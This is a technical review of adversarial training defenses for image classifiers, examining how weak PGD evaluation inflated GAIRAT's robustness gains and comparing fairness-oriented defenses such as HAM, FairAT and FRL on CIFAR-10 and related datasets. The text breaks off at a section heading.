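Many class-fair defenses give some training images more weight than others. An earlier defense, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), weighted images individually to raise average robustness. Its large apparent gain disappeared when other researchers tested it with a different attack. GAIRAT was not designed for fairness between classes, but at least one later defense that was, HAM, uses a very similar weighting rule.

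### Weighting images by how soon they break

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observe that adversarial training strains a network's capacity. A ResNet-18 fits clean training images easily, but after 100 epochs it still makes many errors on attacked ones. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that these images should count for less, because they come to outweigh the smaller number near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

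To estimate an image's distance from the boundary, GAIRAT counts the PGD steps $\kappa$, out of a maximum of $K$, that the image withstands before the model misclassifies it. An image that the model gets wrong even without a perturbation has $\kappa = 0$, and one that withstands the whole attack has $\kappa = K$. The image's loss then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

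which GAIRAT rescales so that the weights in each batch add up to one. A lower $\lambda$ makes the weight fall off sooner. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the values in the main experiments, the weights before rescaling are:

| Steps withstood | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

An image that withstands all ten attack steps gets about 1/22,000 the weight of one the model already misclassifies. Training weights all images equally for the first 60 of 120 epochs, because the step counts mean little before the model has learned much.

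Zhang and colleagues compared GAIRAT with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, using a large network (WRN-32-10) and five training runs. PGD+ is a more intensive version of PGD, with five random starts of 40 steps each.

| Checkpoint and attack | PGD-AT (%) | GAIRAT (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, PGD with 20 steps | 51.96 | 57.81 | +5.85 |
| Best, PGD+ | 51.28 | 55.61 | +4.33 |
| Last, PGD with 20 steps | 46.73 | 53.76 | +7.03 |
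| Last, PGD+ | 46.08 | 50.32 | +4.24 |

Clean accuracy was about one point lower. Part of the gain at the last checkpoint comes from reduced robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images falls late in training while robustness on training images keeps rising. PGD-AT lost five points of test robustness this way.

The paper also contains signs that the gain is weaker under attacks other than PGD. At the last checkpoint, switching to PGD+ lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 3.4 points and PGD-AT's by only 0.7. For a version built on TRADES, the gain at the best checkpoint fell from 6.9 points under PGD to 2.4 under PGD+. In an appendix, the CW attack lowered both GAIRAT and PGD-AT to around 40% accuracy on a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between training on PGD examples and testing with CW, and left it for future work. They concede in their conclusion that GAIRAT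 is not equally robust to all attacks.

The GAIRAT paper reports an AutoAttack result for one model, GAIR-RST, which also learned from 500,000 extra images. It scored 59.64%, while the same method without the new weights scored 59.53%. This small gain is not evidence for GAIRAT's rule. GAIR-RST's loss penalizes changes in the output under PGD with weight $w$ and changes under CW with weight $1-w$. These weights sum to one for every image, so GAIR-RST never pushes an image's total weight toward zero as GAIRAT does.

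### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, used the published code to retrain GAIRAT on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. They then attacked it using PGD with one change, multiplying all the logits by a constant $\alpha$ before computing the cross-entropy. The constant affects only the search for a perturbation and can't change the model's prediction for a given image.

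| Model | PGD, $\alpha=1$ | PGD, $\alpha=10$ | PGD+, $\alpha=1$ | PGD+, $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD fell by about ten points (the paper's abstract gives the drop as 55% to 44%), while PGD-AT's rose by about six. The most informative figure for each model is its lowest, which is 43.3% for GAIRAT and 46.1% for PGD-AT. By that measure, GAIRAT trails PGD-AT by 2.8 points, whereas it led by 4.2 under PGD+.

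Differences between trained models could account for some of the change, because the figures for $\alpha = 1$ are the published ones and those for $\alpha = 10$ come from Hitaj and colleagues' own tests. But they also tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 and found the same pattern, with GAIRAT's accuracy lowest at 10 and PGD-AT's lowest at 1.

Running PGD for longer did not expose the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried up to 100 steps and found that the results had converged, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Checking for convergence helps test whether a search has enough steps, but not whether it is maximizing a useful quantity.

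### Why flat outputs mislead PGD

Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for class $i$, $z_i$ its logit, and $y$ the correct class. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y)\sum_{i\neq y} q_i\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}}.$$

Each term in the sum is a direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, weighted by the share $q_i$. The shares add up to one. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor $1-p_y$ has no effect unless it is so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

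Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0.3, its strongest rival has 0.2, and the other eight classes have 0. The outputs are almost flat, with a probability of just 12.8% for the correct class. The strongest rival is close to winning, yet its share of the gradient is $e^{0.2}/(e^{0.2}+8)$, or 13%, barely more than the 11% it would get if all nine wrong classes were tied. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the shares:

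| Scale $\alpha$ | Share of the strongest rival | Share of each other wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 48% | 6.5% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Without scaling, PGD mostly raises the scores of classes that are unlikely to become the model's prediction. Suppose it can make only one of two perturbations. The first raises the strongest incorrect class from 0.2 to 0.31, which makes the model misclassify the image. The second keeps that class at 0.2 and raises the other eight incorrect classes from 0 to 0.05, which doesn't change the prediction.

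| Perturbation | Increase in loss, $\alpha=1$ | Increase in loss, $\alpha=10$ | Model fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the strongest rival | 0.013 | 0.349 | Yes |
| Raise the other eight classes | 0.038 | 0.137 | No |

At the ordinary scale, the unsuccessful perturbation raises the loss almost three times as much as the successful one. Even an optimizer that maximized this loss perfectly would choose the unsuccessful perturbation, so extra optimization steps don't help. At scale 10, the successful perturbation has the higher loss.

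Scaling weakens the attack on a confident model, because multiplying a large margin by ten pushes the probability of the correct class so close to one that the gradient nearly vanishes. This explains why PGD-AT looked more robust at $\alpha = 10$. The CW loss avoids both problems, because it always compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, and scaling the logits does not change the direction of its gradient. A large drop in accuracy from PGD to CW is therefore an easy warning sign.

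### Seven training methods under the same attacks

Hitaj and colleagues suspected that AutoAttack would also expose GAIRAT but did not test this. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, ran that test on GAIRAT and several related defenses:

- **MAIL** sets each image's weight from the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and its strongest rival.
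- **MART** puts more emphasis on images that the model misclassifies.
- **MMA** adapts the size of the training perturbation to each image.
- **EWAT** adds extra weight to images on which the model's output has high entropy, meaning that it is spread over many classes.

They trained each method three times on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant and first ran PGD and each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately. Nearly all the methods that emphasize difficult images beat PGD-AT under PGD and APGD-CE, which both use the cross-entropy loss, but did worse than PGD-AT against the worst-case attack.

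The table shows robust accuracies in percent, with 100 steps for PGD and CW. The last column gives the average logit margin on attacked training images at the end of training. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. SOVR is Kanai and colleagues' own method.

| Method | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 3.66 |
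| MART | 54.0 | 48.7 | 46.9 | 3.46 |
| MMA | 51.6 | 51.0 | 37.2 | −0.56 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 0.26 |
| MAIL | 55.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 0.03 |
| EWAT | 52.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 2.25 |
| SOVR | 50.9 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 4.34 |

GAIRAT's accuracy is 9.5 points higher than PGD-AT's under PGD but 10.3 points lower under AutoAttack. It is already lower in the CW column. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them, reduces GAIRAT's accuracy to 47.4%, well below its accuracy under PGD. Against PGD-AT, SPSA is weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 56.8% compared with 52.5%. When an attack that estimates gradients does much better than one that computes them, the defense is probably hiding useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

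The reversal also occurred on a larger network, where GAIRAT scored higher than PGD-AT under PGD (62.9% vs. 55.1%) but lower under AutoAttack (41.8% vs. 51.9%). The 41.8% is close to the 43.3% that Hitaj and colleagues measured on a similar network with scaled PGD+. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT scored lower than PGD-AT under both attacks.

The way Kanai and colleagues chose checkpoints may exaggerate GAIRAT's loss. They stopped training where robust accuracy on the test set under PGD was highest, which can favor a checkpoint where PGD overstates robustness more than usual. A checkpoint chosen with AutoAttack might do somewhat better, but it would have to recover ten points to match PGD-AT.

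Kanai and colleagues explain the failures through the margins. A logit function has a Lipschitz constant $L_i$ if changing every color value by at most $\epsilon$ can change the logit by at most $L_i\epsilon$. No permitted perturbation can alter the answer if

$$z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i \ \ge\ \big(\max_i L_i + L_y\big)\,\epsilon.$$

A large margin or small Lipschitz constants therefore protect an image. A small margin alone doesn't show that an image is vulnerable, because dividing all logits by ten shrinks both sides of the inequality equally and leaves robustness unchanged. Lipschitz constants are hard to compute for deep networks, so Kanai and colleagues used the size of each logit's gradient at the image instead, which gives a rough estimate rather than a guarantee. By that estimate, most of the methods that emphasize difficult images left more images unprotected than PGD-AT did, and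 methods with more unprotected images tended to do worse under AutoAttack.

With PGD-AT, the training images form two groups, one with small margins and one with large margins. With GAIRAT and MAIL, they form a single group with margins close to zero. The weights did not raise the margins of difficult images, and easy images lost protection because their margins were smaller than with PGD-AT.

GAIRAT's rule makes this outcome likely. Once an image withstands all ten PGD steps, its weight is almost zero, so the loss puts little pressure on training to increase its margin. Because the weights depend on PGD, an image whose flat outputs mislead PGD also loses its weight, even if another attack would break it easily. Kanai and colleagues saw the failure even at $\lambda = 3$, a milder setting than Zhang and colleagues used. At that setting, an image that withstands all ten steps still has a weight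 of 0.018.

For the images with the smallest margins, SOVR replaces cross-entropy with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It gives no image a weight near zero. Kanai and colleagues, who have an interest in SOVR's success, report that it is 1.6 points behind PGD-AT under PGD but 1.4 points ahead under AutoAttack. A researcher who tested only with PGD would therefore have chosen GAIRAT over SOVR.

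### Whether class weights have the same weakness

A class-weighted defense gives every image in a class, such as cats, the same weight, whether or not the image withstands PGD. A robust image therefore keeps a high weight in a weak class and usually a moderate weight in a strong one. This removes GAIRAT's direct link between withstanding PGD and dropping out of training.

The size of the weights matters too. Kanai and colleagues analyze a simplified problem in which training can move one image's logits freely. With $K$ classes and a constant weight $w$, after a long training time $t$ the margin under cross-entropy is approximately

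$$\ln\big(Kwt + 1 - (K-1)\ln(K-1)\big).$$

For large $t$, doubling the weight adds only about $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ to the margin, and halving it removes the same amount. GAIRAT's extreme weights differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, which corresponds to a margin difference of ten. In real training, images share parameters and the weights change, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that moderate class weights should reduce the margins of strong classes only slightly, and that extra weight is an inefficient way to strengthen weak ones.

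EWAT multiplies each image's loss by one plus a weight, so no image counts less than it would without the extra weight. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.2%, which differs from PGD-AT's by no more than the variation between runs. Avoiding weights near zero seems to have prevented the collapse, but the extra weight brought no clear benefit.

Results for class-fair defenses support the same conclusion, and none of those below resembles GAIRAT's 20-point swing. Zhao and colleagues found that FRL's worst-class gain over TRADES was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, and that WAT was still 3.6 points ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack. Li and Liu found that WAT had higher robust accuracy than TRADES on cat and deer under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) introduces another class-weighting method, FAAL, and reports that its worst-class accuracy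 under AutoAttack is about 2.6 points above FRL's when both methods fine-tune existing models.

Class weighting could still fail much as GAIRAT did if it gave some classes almost no weight for much of training. A defense can also flatten its outputs in other ways, as BAT does with a term in its training loss. Each method should therefore be tested separately under CW or AutoAttack.

### HAM: dropping the easy examples

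Lin, Ji and colleagues (2023) proposed HAM in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* to help weak classes without using class weights. They observed that PGD-AT produces many over-confident adversarial examples, meaning attacked images that the model classifies with more confidence than the clean originals. These made up 27.7% of airplane images but only 4.1% of cat images and 3.3% of deer images. They concluded that ordinary adversarial training trains the model too much on images that are already robust, which belong mostly to strong classes.

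HAM begins each attack with three PGD steps. If the model still classifies the image correctly, HAM gives the image a weight of zero and drops it for that epoch. The remaining images go through the other seven steps and receive the weight

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\max_j \big\|f(x^{j+1}) - f(x^{j})\big\|_1 + \lambda\Big),$$

where $f(x^j)$ is the vector of logits after step $j$. Images whose logits jump furthest in a single step count most. On CIFAR-10, HAM starts after epoch 50 of 120. Dropping images early also cuts the time per epoch from 142 to 78 seconds.

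This rule is harsher than GAIRAT's. About 53.6% of the training images withstand the first three steps of the attack, but roughly a quarter of those would fail by the tenth. HAM therefore drops about 13% of all training images even though the full attack can break them.

Lin and colleagues published a revised version in 2025 that adds CFA to the comparison and repeats the experiments three times. Both versions test robustness with 20 steps of PGD and report no results under CW or AutoAttack. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their CIFAR-10 results are:

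| Method | Average under PGD (%) | Worst class under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 43.4 | 14.5 |
| FRL, reweighting | 43.6 | 19.9 |
| FRL, reweighting and remargining | 46.6 | 27.2 |
| BAT | 50.2 | 24.1 |
| CFA | 55.9 | 33.6 |
| HAM | 52.0 | 35.8 |

HAM's worst-class gain over PGD-AT is 21.3 points, far more than the gains reported for most class-fair defenses, partly because its PGD-AT baseline is weak. Zhao and colleagues' PGD-AT model did about six points better under PGD, both on average and in its worst class. The weaker baseline looks like a model from the end of training, after robust overfitting has set in. The 2025 version also includes only the reweighting form of FRL, which HAM beats by 15.9 points in the worst class. HAM beats the stronger form, which appears only in the 2023 version, by 8.6 points.

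The choice of images to drop affects the PGD score. Dropping between 10% and 40% of images at random left worst-class accuracy between 15.2% and 16.5%, and dropping the hard images instead of the easy ones gave 16.1%. These controls show that training on fewer images isn't enough by itself to produce the gain. But they use the same attack as the main results, so they can't show whether the model became more robust or its outputs only mislead PGD.

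Results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, give reason to suspect the second explanation. HAM raised average accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 61.7%. Kanai and colleagues measured a similar rise for GAIRAT with the same type of network, from 50.6% to 60.4%. But under AutoAttack, GAIRAT was eight points behind PGD-AT.

Combining HAM with MART gives an even more surprising result. Worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD rises to 49.0%, from 24.5% for MART alone. That is slightly above the average accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' TRADES model under AutoAttack, and 18 points above the best worst-class accuracy in their AutoAttack comparison. The figures are not directly comparable because the attacks differ, but the combination should be tested with a margin-based attack before anyone treats such a large gain as robustness.

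HAM may still help weak classes. Its weights depend on changes in the logits, unlike GAIRAT's, and it starts with 50 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. But the evidence for it as a fairness method comes from the one type of attack that did not reveal GAIRAT's weakness.

### FairAT: augmenting the hard examples

*Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also works with individual images. Its method, FairAT, identifies hard examples by their high cross-entropy and adds altered copies of them to increase their diversity. An announcement of the paper, Frontiers Journals' *Fair Adversarial Training by Identifying and Augmenting Hard Examples* (2025), says FairAT selects examples by the model's uncertainty, which closely follows the differences in robustness between classes. It also says future work should reduce the computation needed for training.

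The abstract reports gains of 2.13 points in average robustness and 4.50 points in worst-class robustness on CIFAR-10 with a large network, WRN-28-10. These gains are hard to judge because the abstract mentions tests under various attacks but does not specify the attack or baseline for either figure.

FairAT's method gives less reason for suspicion than HAM. Augmenting hard images does not require setting the weights of easy ones to zero, so FairAT lacks the feature that removed the margins in GAIRAT. FairAT also reports higher average and worst-class robustness. If both figures come from a strong attack, they are evidence that the method does not simply trade robustness on strong classes for robustness on weak ones.

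### Attacks fitted to the defense

Hitaj and colleagues designed scaled PGD as a simple adaptive attack on GAIRAT. They noticed that GAIRAT rescales the training loss, suspected that its outputs would be sensitive to scale, and changed PGD accordingly. Zhao and colleagues, Li and Liu, and Lin and colleagues instead evaluated class-fair defenses with general-purpose attacks. Lee and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' A3, which adapts to each model automatically but does not target any particular fairness method.

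AutoAttack, a general-purpose attack, exposed GAIRAT's weakness without any knowledge of its weighting rule. A class-fair defense that keeps its gain under AutoAttack has therefore passed a test that GAIRAT failed, though it may still have another kind of weakness.

For a defense that weights or drops images, a suitable attack would run PGD at several logit scales and count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. Hitaj and colleagues chose one scale for the whole test set, but the best scale depends on an image's margin, and margins can differ systematically between classes. A single scale could therefore work well on cats and poorly on cars, which would distort the comparison between classes. Lin and colleagues have released HAM's code, so others can run this test on it.

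## Fair Robust Learning: one method, many measured gains

Fair Robust Learning (FRL) adjusts training for whole classes, so it lacks the image-level rule that made GAIRAT fail. Xu and colleagues proposed it in the same paper that described the robustness gap between classes, and researchers have since retrained it for comparison with several later defenses. On CIFAR-10, FRL's worst-class robust accuracy ranges from 6.8 points below that of TRADES to 15.2 points above it, depending on the study and the version of TRADES.

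### Constraints, weights and margins

FRL aims for a model whose errors differ little between classes, both on clean images and under attack. Let $R_{nat}(i)$ be the share of clean images in class $i$ that the model gets wrong, and $R_{rob}(i)$ the share it gets wrong under attack. Without the $(i)$, the symbols stand for averages over all classes. The training problem is

$$\min_f R_{rob} \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{nat}(i) - R_{nat} \le \tau_1, \quad R_{rob}(i) - R_{rob} \le \tau_2 \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

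A threshold of 0.05 means that no class may have an error more than five points above the average.

Robust error includes images that the model already misclassifies when clean, so extra weight on a class's robust error also puts extra weight on its clean error. To control the two separately, FRL splits robust error into clean error and boundary error $R_{bndy}(i)$, the share of images that the model classifies correctly until an attacker alters them. It applies $\tau_2$ to the boundary error. During training, FRL uses the KL term from TRADES in place of the boundary error.

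A neural network can't be trained directly under such constraints, so FRL turns them into penalties:

$$L = R_{nat} + R_{bndy} + \sum_i \phi^i_{nat}\big(R_{nat}(i) - R_{nat} - \tau_1\big)^+ + \sum_i \phi^i_{bndy}\big(R_{bndy}(i) - R_{bndy} - \tau_2\big)^+$$

The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only classes over the threshold add to the loss. The multipliers $\phi$ set the price of each violation, and FRL adjusts them as it goes:

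1. Start from a model that has already had adversarial training, with all multipliers at zero.
2. Measure each class's clean and boundary error on 300 validation images per class, taken out of the training set.
3. Change each multiplier in proportion to the violation, for example $\phi^i_{nat} \leftarrow \phi^i_{nat} + \alpha\,(R_{nat}(i) - R_{nat} - \tau_1)$, with $\alpha = 0.05$ at first.
4. Train the model with the new multipliers and return to step 2.

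In Xu and colleagues' PGD-AT model, the worst class has a clean error of 33.8%, and the average is 15.5%. This 18.3-point gap exceeds a five-point threshold by 13.3 points, so one update adds about 0.007 to the class's multiplier. If no other class is over the threshold and the multiplier reaches 0.1, the formula gives this class's clean error 1.9 times its ordinary weight and every other class's 0.9 times. These weights are far milder than GAIRAT's. The other classes lose weight because the penalty subtracts the average, which includes them.

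However, the validation measurements are noisy. At 65% accuracy, 300 images give a standard error of 2.8 points, more than half the five-point threshold.

Reweighting alone did little for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary error of deer up to 4.5 times the weight of other classes, it fell, but the clean error of deer rose. Enlarging the perturbation limit for deer during training, by up to 2.5 times, lowered both boundary and robust error without raising clean error. FRL's second technique, remargining, therefore gives each class its own limit:

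$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \exp\big(\alpha^*(R_{bndy}(i) - \tau_2)\big)$$

No limit may exceed 16/255, twice the usual size. The printed formula leaves out the average, so it would enlarge every class's limit until it reached that cap, since even cars have a boundary error of 28%. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average when adapting remargining for their own method, which is probably what Xu and colleagues intended.

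### The original claim

Xu and colleagues tested reweighting, remargining and the combination on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant, using 20-step PGD. They reported a worst-class robust error of around 70% for the combination, 10 to 15 points lower than ordinary adversarial training. Converted from errors to accuracies, their results at a threshold of 0.05 are (in percent):

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
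|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 85.4 | 68.8 | 42.3 | 15.3 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| FRL, reweighting | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| FRL, remargining | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| FRL, both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

The claim holds against PGD-AT and against TRADES at $\beta = 1$, where the gains are 13.2 and 15.2 points, but the gain against TRADES at $\beta = 6$ is 8.1 points. Whether FRL lowers average robustness also depends on the baseline. FRL's average robustness is 3.7 points higher than PGD-AT's but 3.4 points lower than that of TRADES at $\beta = 6$.

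TRADES at $\beta = 6$ is the more informative baseline because FRL's loss also contains the KL term. Switching from PGD-AT to this version of TRADES raises worst-class accuracy by 5.1 points without any fairness constraint.

On a larger network, WRN28, FRL's gain over TRADES at $\beta = 6$ was only 4.7 points, and average robustness was 5.9 points lower. On SVHN with the smaller network, FRL gained 12.6 points, and average robustness was only 0.8 points lower.

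FRL narrows the differences between classes, but its thresholds don't guarantee how far, and it exceeded them on the test images. With the threshold set at five points, the combined version's worst-class clean and boundary errors were 9.8 and 8.8 points above their respective averages. FRL also exceeded the looser threshold of seven points.

### What later authors measured

Most later comparisons use the combined version. All results below are for CIFAR-10. The rows from Lee and colleagues use FRL's own training setup, and the other FRL models use a threshold of 0.05. WRN-34-10 is a large network, and the other models are ResNet-18 or a close variant.

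| Source | Attack | Baseline | Worst class, baseline (%) | Worst class, FRL (%) | Worst-class gain | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PGD | PGD-AT | 17.3 | 30.5 | +13.2 | +3.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | PGD | TRADES | 22.4 | 30.5 | +8.1 | −3.4 |
| BAT paper | PGD | PGD-AT | 18.8 | 19.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| BAT paper | PGD | TRADES | 26.2 | 19.4 | −6.8 | −6.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | A3 | TRADES | 20.5 | 25.8 | +5.3 | −4.1 |
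| Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | PGD-AT | 16.8 | 28.1 | +11.3 | +0.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | TRADES | 25.9 | 28.1 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| FAAL paper, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | PGD-AT | 24.4 | 33.1 | +8.7 | −5.5 |
| FAAL paper, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 23.2 | 35.4 | +12.2 | −2.5 |

The poorest result for FRL comes from Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, which introduced BAT. They used FRL's published code and 20-step PGD, as in the original tests. FRL's worst-class robust error was 80.6%, compared with 81.2% for PGD-AT and 73.8% for TRADES. At a threshold of 0.07, FRL's error was 76.2%, five points better than PGD-AT but still worse than TRADES. They conclude that class reweighting is "not actually useful to robust fairness", which is too strong given the five-point gain.

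Both groups used PGD, so a stronger attack can't explain why FRL did so much worse in this test. FRL's worst-class clean error was almost the same in the two papers, at 26.9% and 26.8%, but its worst-class boundary error was 53.7% in Sun and colleagues' test and 44.5% in the original one. Xu and colleagues got a worst-class boundary error of 54.2% with reweighting alone, so remargining may have had little effect in Sun and colleagues' test.

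Lee and colleagues also ran FRL in the training setup they used for every other method. That setup left the worst-class gain nearly unchanged, at 5.2 points, but reduced the loss in average robustness from 4.1 to 2.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues' results come close to the original claim if PGD-AT is the baseline. FRL raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.3 points without lowering the average. But TRADES alone accounts for 9.1 of those points, leaving 2.2 for FRL's fairness technique.

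On other datasets, later authors found little or no gain:

- **CIFAR-100:** FRL and TRADES both had a worst-class accuracy of 3% under PGD in Sun and colleagues' test, and both had 1.33% under A3 in Lee and colleagues' common setup. In Zhao and colleagues' average over the ten weakest classes, FRL was 0.4 points behind TRADES under AutoAttack.
- **STL-10:** Lee and colleagues measured a gain of 1.0 point with FRL's own setup, while average robustness fell by 1.7. Worst-class clean accuracy fell from 39.3% to 31.3%, although FRL is supposed to even out clean accuracy too.
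- **ImageNette**, a ten-class subset of ImageNet: Sun and colleagues measured gains over TRADES of 0.6 and 0.9 points at the two thresholds, with average robustness more than 2.5 points lower.

All of these worst-class differences are small enough to be noise.

### The gain under stronger attacks

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, the FAAL paper, provides the best evidence on how the attack affects FRL's gain. It applies FRL to four WRN-34-10 models and tests each model with the same attacks before and after. One of the models, TRADES-AWP, adds adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

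| Starting model | Threshold | Gain under PGD | Gain under CW | Gain under AutoAttack | Change in average, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0.05 | +8.2 | +8.3 | +8.7 | −5.5 |
| PGD-AT | 0.07 | +7.2 | +7.2 | +7.3 | −2.9 |
| TRADES | 0.05 | +13.5 | +11.5 | +12.2 | −2.5 |
| TRADES | 0.07 | +12.1 | +12.0 | +11.4 | −1.2 |
| MART | 0.05 | +5.0 | +9.3 | +9.7 | −1.8 |
| MART | 0.07 | +3.5 | +7.3 | +8.3 | −3.2 |
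| TRADES-AWP | 0.05 | +2.9 | +7.5 | +1.9 | −9.7 |
| TRADES-AWP | 0.07 | +2.1 | +5.0 | +2.8 | −9.7 |

The gain was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD in five of the eight cases, and smaller by at most 1.3 points in the other three. The mean gain rose from 6.8 to 7.8 points. MART accounts for all of that rise, because PGD overstates its robustness. Without the two MART cases, the mean gain falls from 7.7 to 7.4 points. The MART model's worst-class accuracy drops from 32.5% under PGD to 22.0% under AutoAttack, while the FRL model trained from it at a threshold of 0.05 drops only from 37.5% to 31.7%.

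In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FRL's gain over TRADES grew by about a point on ResNet-18, as noted earlier, but shrank from 7.8 to 6.3 points on MobileNet-v2. FRL doesn't show the large drop from PGD to CW that was a warning sign for GAIRAT. On ResNet-18, its worst-class accuracy fell by 1.3 points between these attacks, compared with 3.3 points for TRADES.

So PGD did not create FRL's gain. An attack designed specifically for FRL could still lower it, but none of these comparisons includes one.

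### The starting model and the cost to other classes

FRL fine-tunes an existing model, and its gain depends far more on that model than on the choice of attack. In the FAAL paper's AutoAttack results, FRL with a threshold of 0.05 gains 12.2 points when it starts from a TRADES model but only 1.9 when it starts from a TRADES-AWP model, which also loses 9.7 points of average robustness.

TRADES-AWP was the most robust of the four starting models, both on average and in its worst class. After FRL, it was the least robust on both measures. This is likely because FRL fine-tunes without perturbing the weights, which undoes what AWP had achieved. Results from the FAAL paper's own fine-tuning method support this explanation. Starting from the same model, that method lost 6.3 points of average robustness without weight perturbation and only about two with it.

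The change in the average understates the cost to the stronger classes, because the average includes the weak class that improved. With ten classes, the other nine must have lost at least

$$\frac{10 \times (\text{drop in average}) + (\text{worst-class gain})}{9}$$

points each on average. At a threshold of 0.05, this comes to 4.2 points for the model that started from TRADES, 7.1 for PGD-AT and 11.0 for TRADES-AWP. The first might be an acceptable price for 12 more points on the weakest class. The last is a poor trade by almost any standard, since it buys fewer than two points.

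### Threshold, checkpoint and network

The threshold explains little of the disagreement. In Xu and colleagues' tests of the combined version, the stricter threshold raised worst-class robustness by 0.7 to 2.3 points across two datasets and two networks. In the FAAL paper, it raised worst-class robustness by 0.8 to 1.4 points for three starting models and lowered it by 0.9 points for a fourth, TRADES-AWP. Only Sun and colleagues found a large difference, 4.4 points in favor of the looser threshold, which is another reason to suspect something went wrong in their run at 0.05.

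Choosing the best result could explain more. Lee and colleagues reported FRL's results with the highest worst-class accuracy, and the FAAL paper reports the best results from 80 epochs of fine-tuning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, FRL's worst-class accuracy had a spread of about 1.1 points. If checkpoints varied independently by that amount around the same level, the best of 40 would be about 2.4 points above the average, and the best of 80 about 2.7 points above. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller.

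Subtracting the full 2.4 points would reduce Lee and colleagues' gain from 5.3 to about 3. That is close to the 2.2 that Zhao and colleagues found when they used the same selection rule for FRL and TRADES. A similar correction would leave more than nine points of the FAAL paper's 12.2-point gain. A lucky checkpoint could therefore plausibly explain some of the smaller gains, but not the largest.

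The effect of the network is harder to isolate. In Zhao and colleagues' results, FRL's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same on ResNet-18 (28.1%) and the lighter MobileNet-v2 (28.4%). Its gain over TRADES was larger on MobileNet-v2, at 6.3 points instead of 2.2, because TRADES did worse there, with 22.1% instead of 25.9%.

FRL reached a higher worst-class accuracy on the FAAL paper's much larger network, 35.4% when it started from TRADES. But a larger network does not guarantee a larger gain over TRADES. That gain shrank when Xu and colleagues moved from ResNet-18 to WRN28, because FRL improved by 2.4 points and TRADES by 5.8.

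The FAAL paper's TRADES model also has unusually low worst-class accuracy for its size, at 23.2% with an average of 52.5%. Lee and colleagues trained a WRN28 network with TRADES that had 26.2% accuracy on its worst class and 54.0% on average under A3. The networks and attacks differ slightly, but against that baseline FRL's gain would be about nine points instead of twelve, even before correcting for the choice of checkpoint.

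## Balance Adversarial Training: a reported gain that reversed

Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) changes where the training attack stops, without setting separate weights or limits for each class. Sun and colleagues, who published it at AAAI in 2023, reported a worst-class gain of 3.5 points over TRADES on CIFAR-10. Two later groups retrained BAT on the same dataset and type of network, and both found that it did worse than TRADES on the worst class. Their results suggest that the reversal has a cause other than the weak attack in the original test, which would be the obvious explanation.

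### Training at the decision boundary

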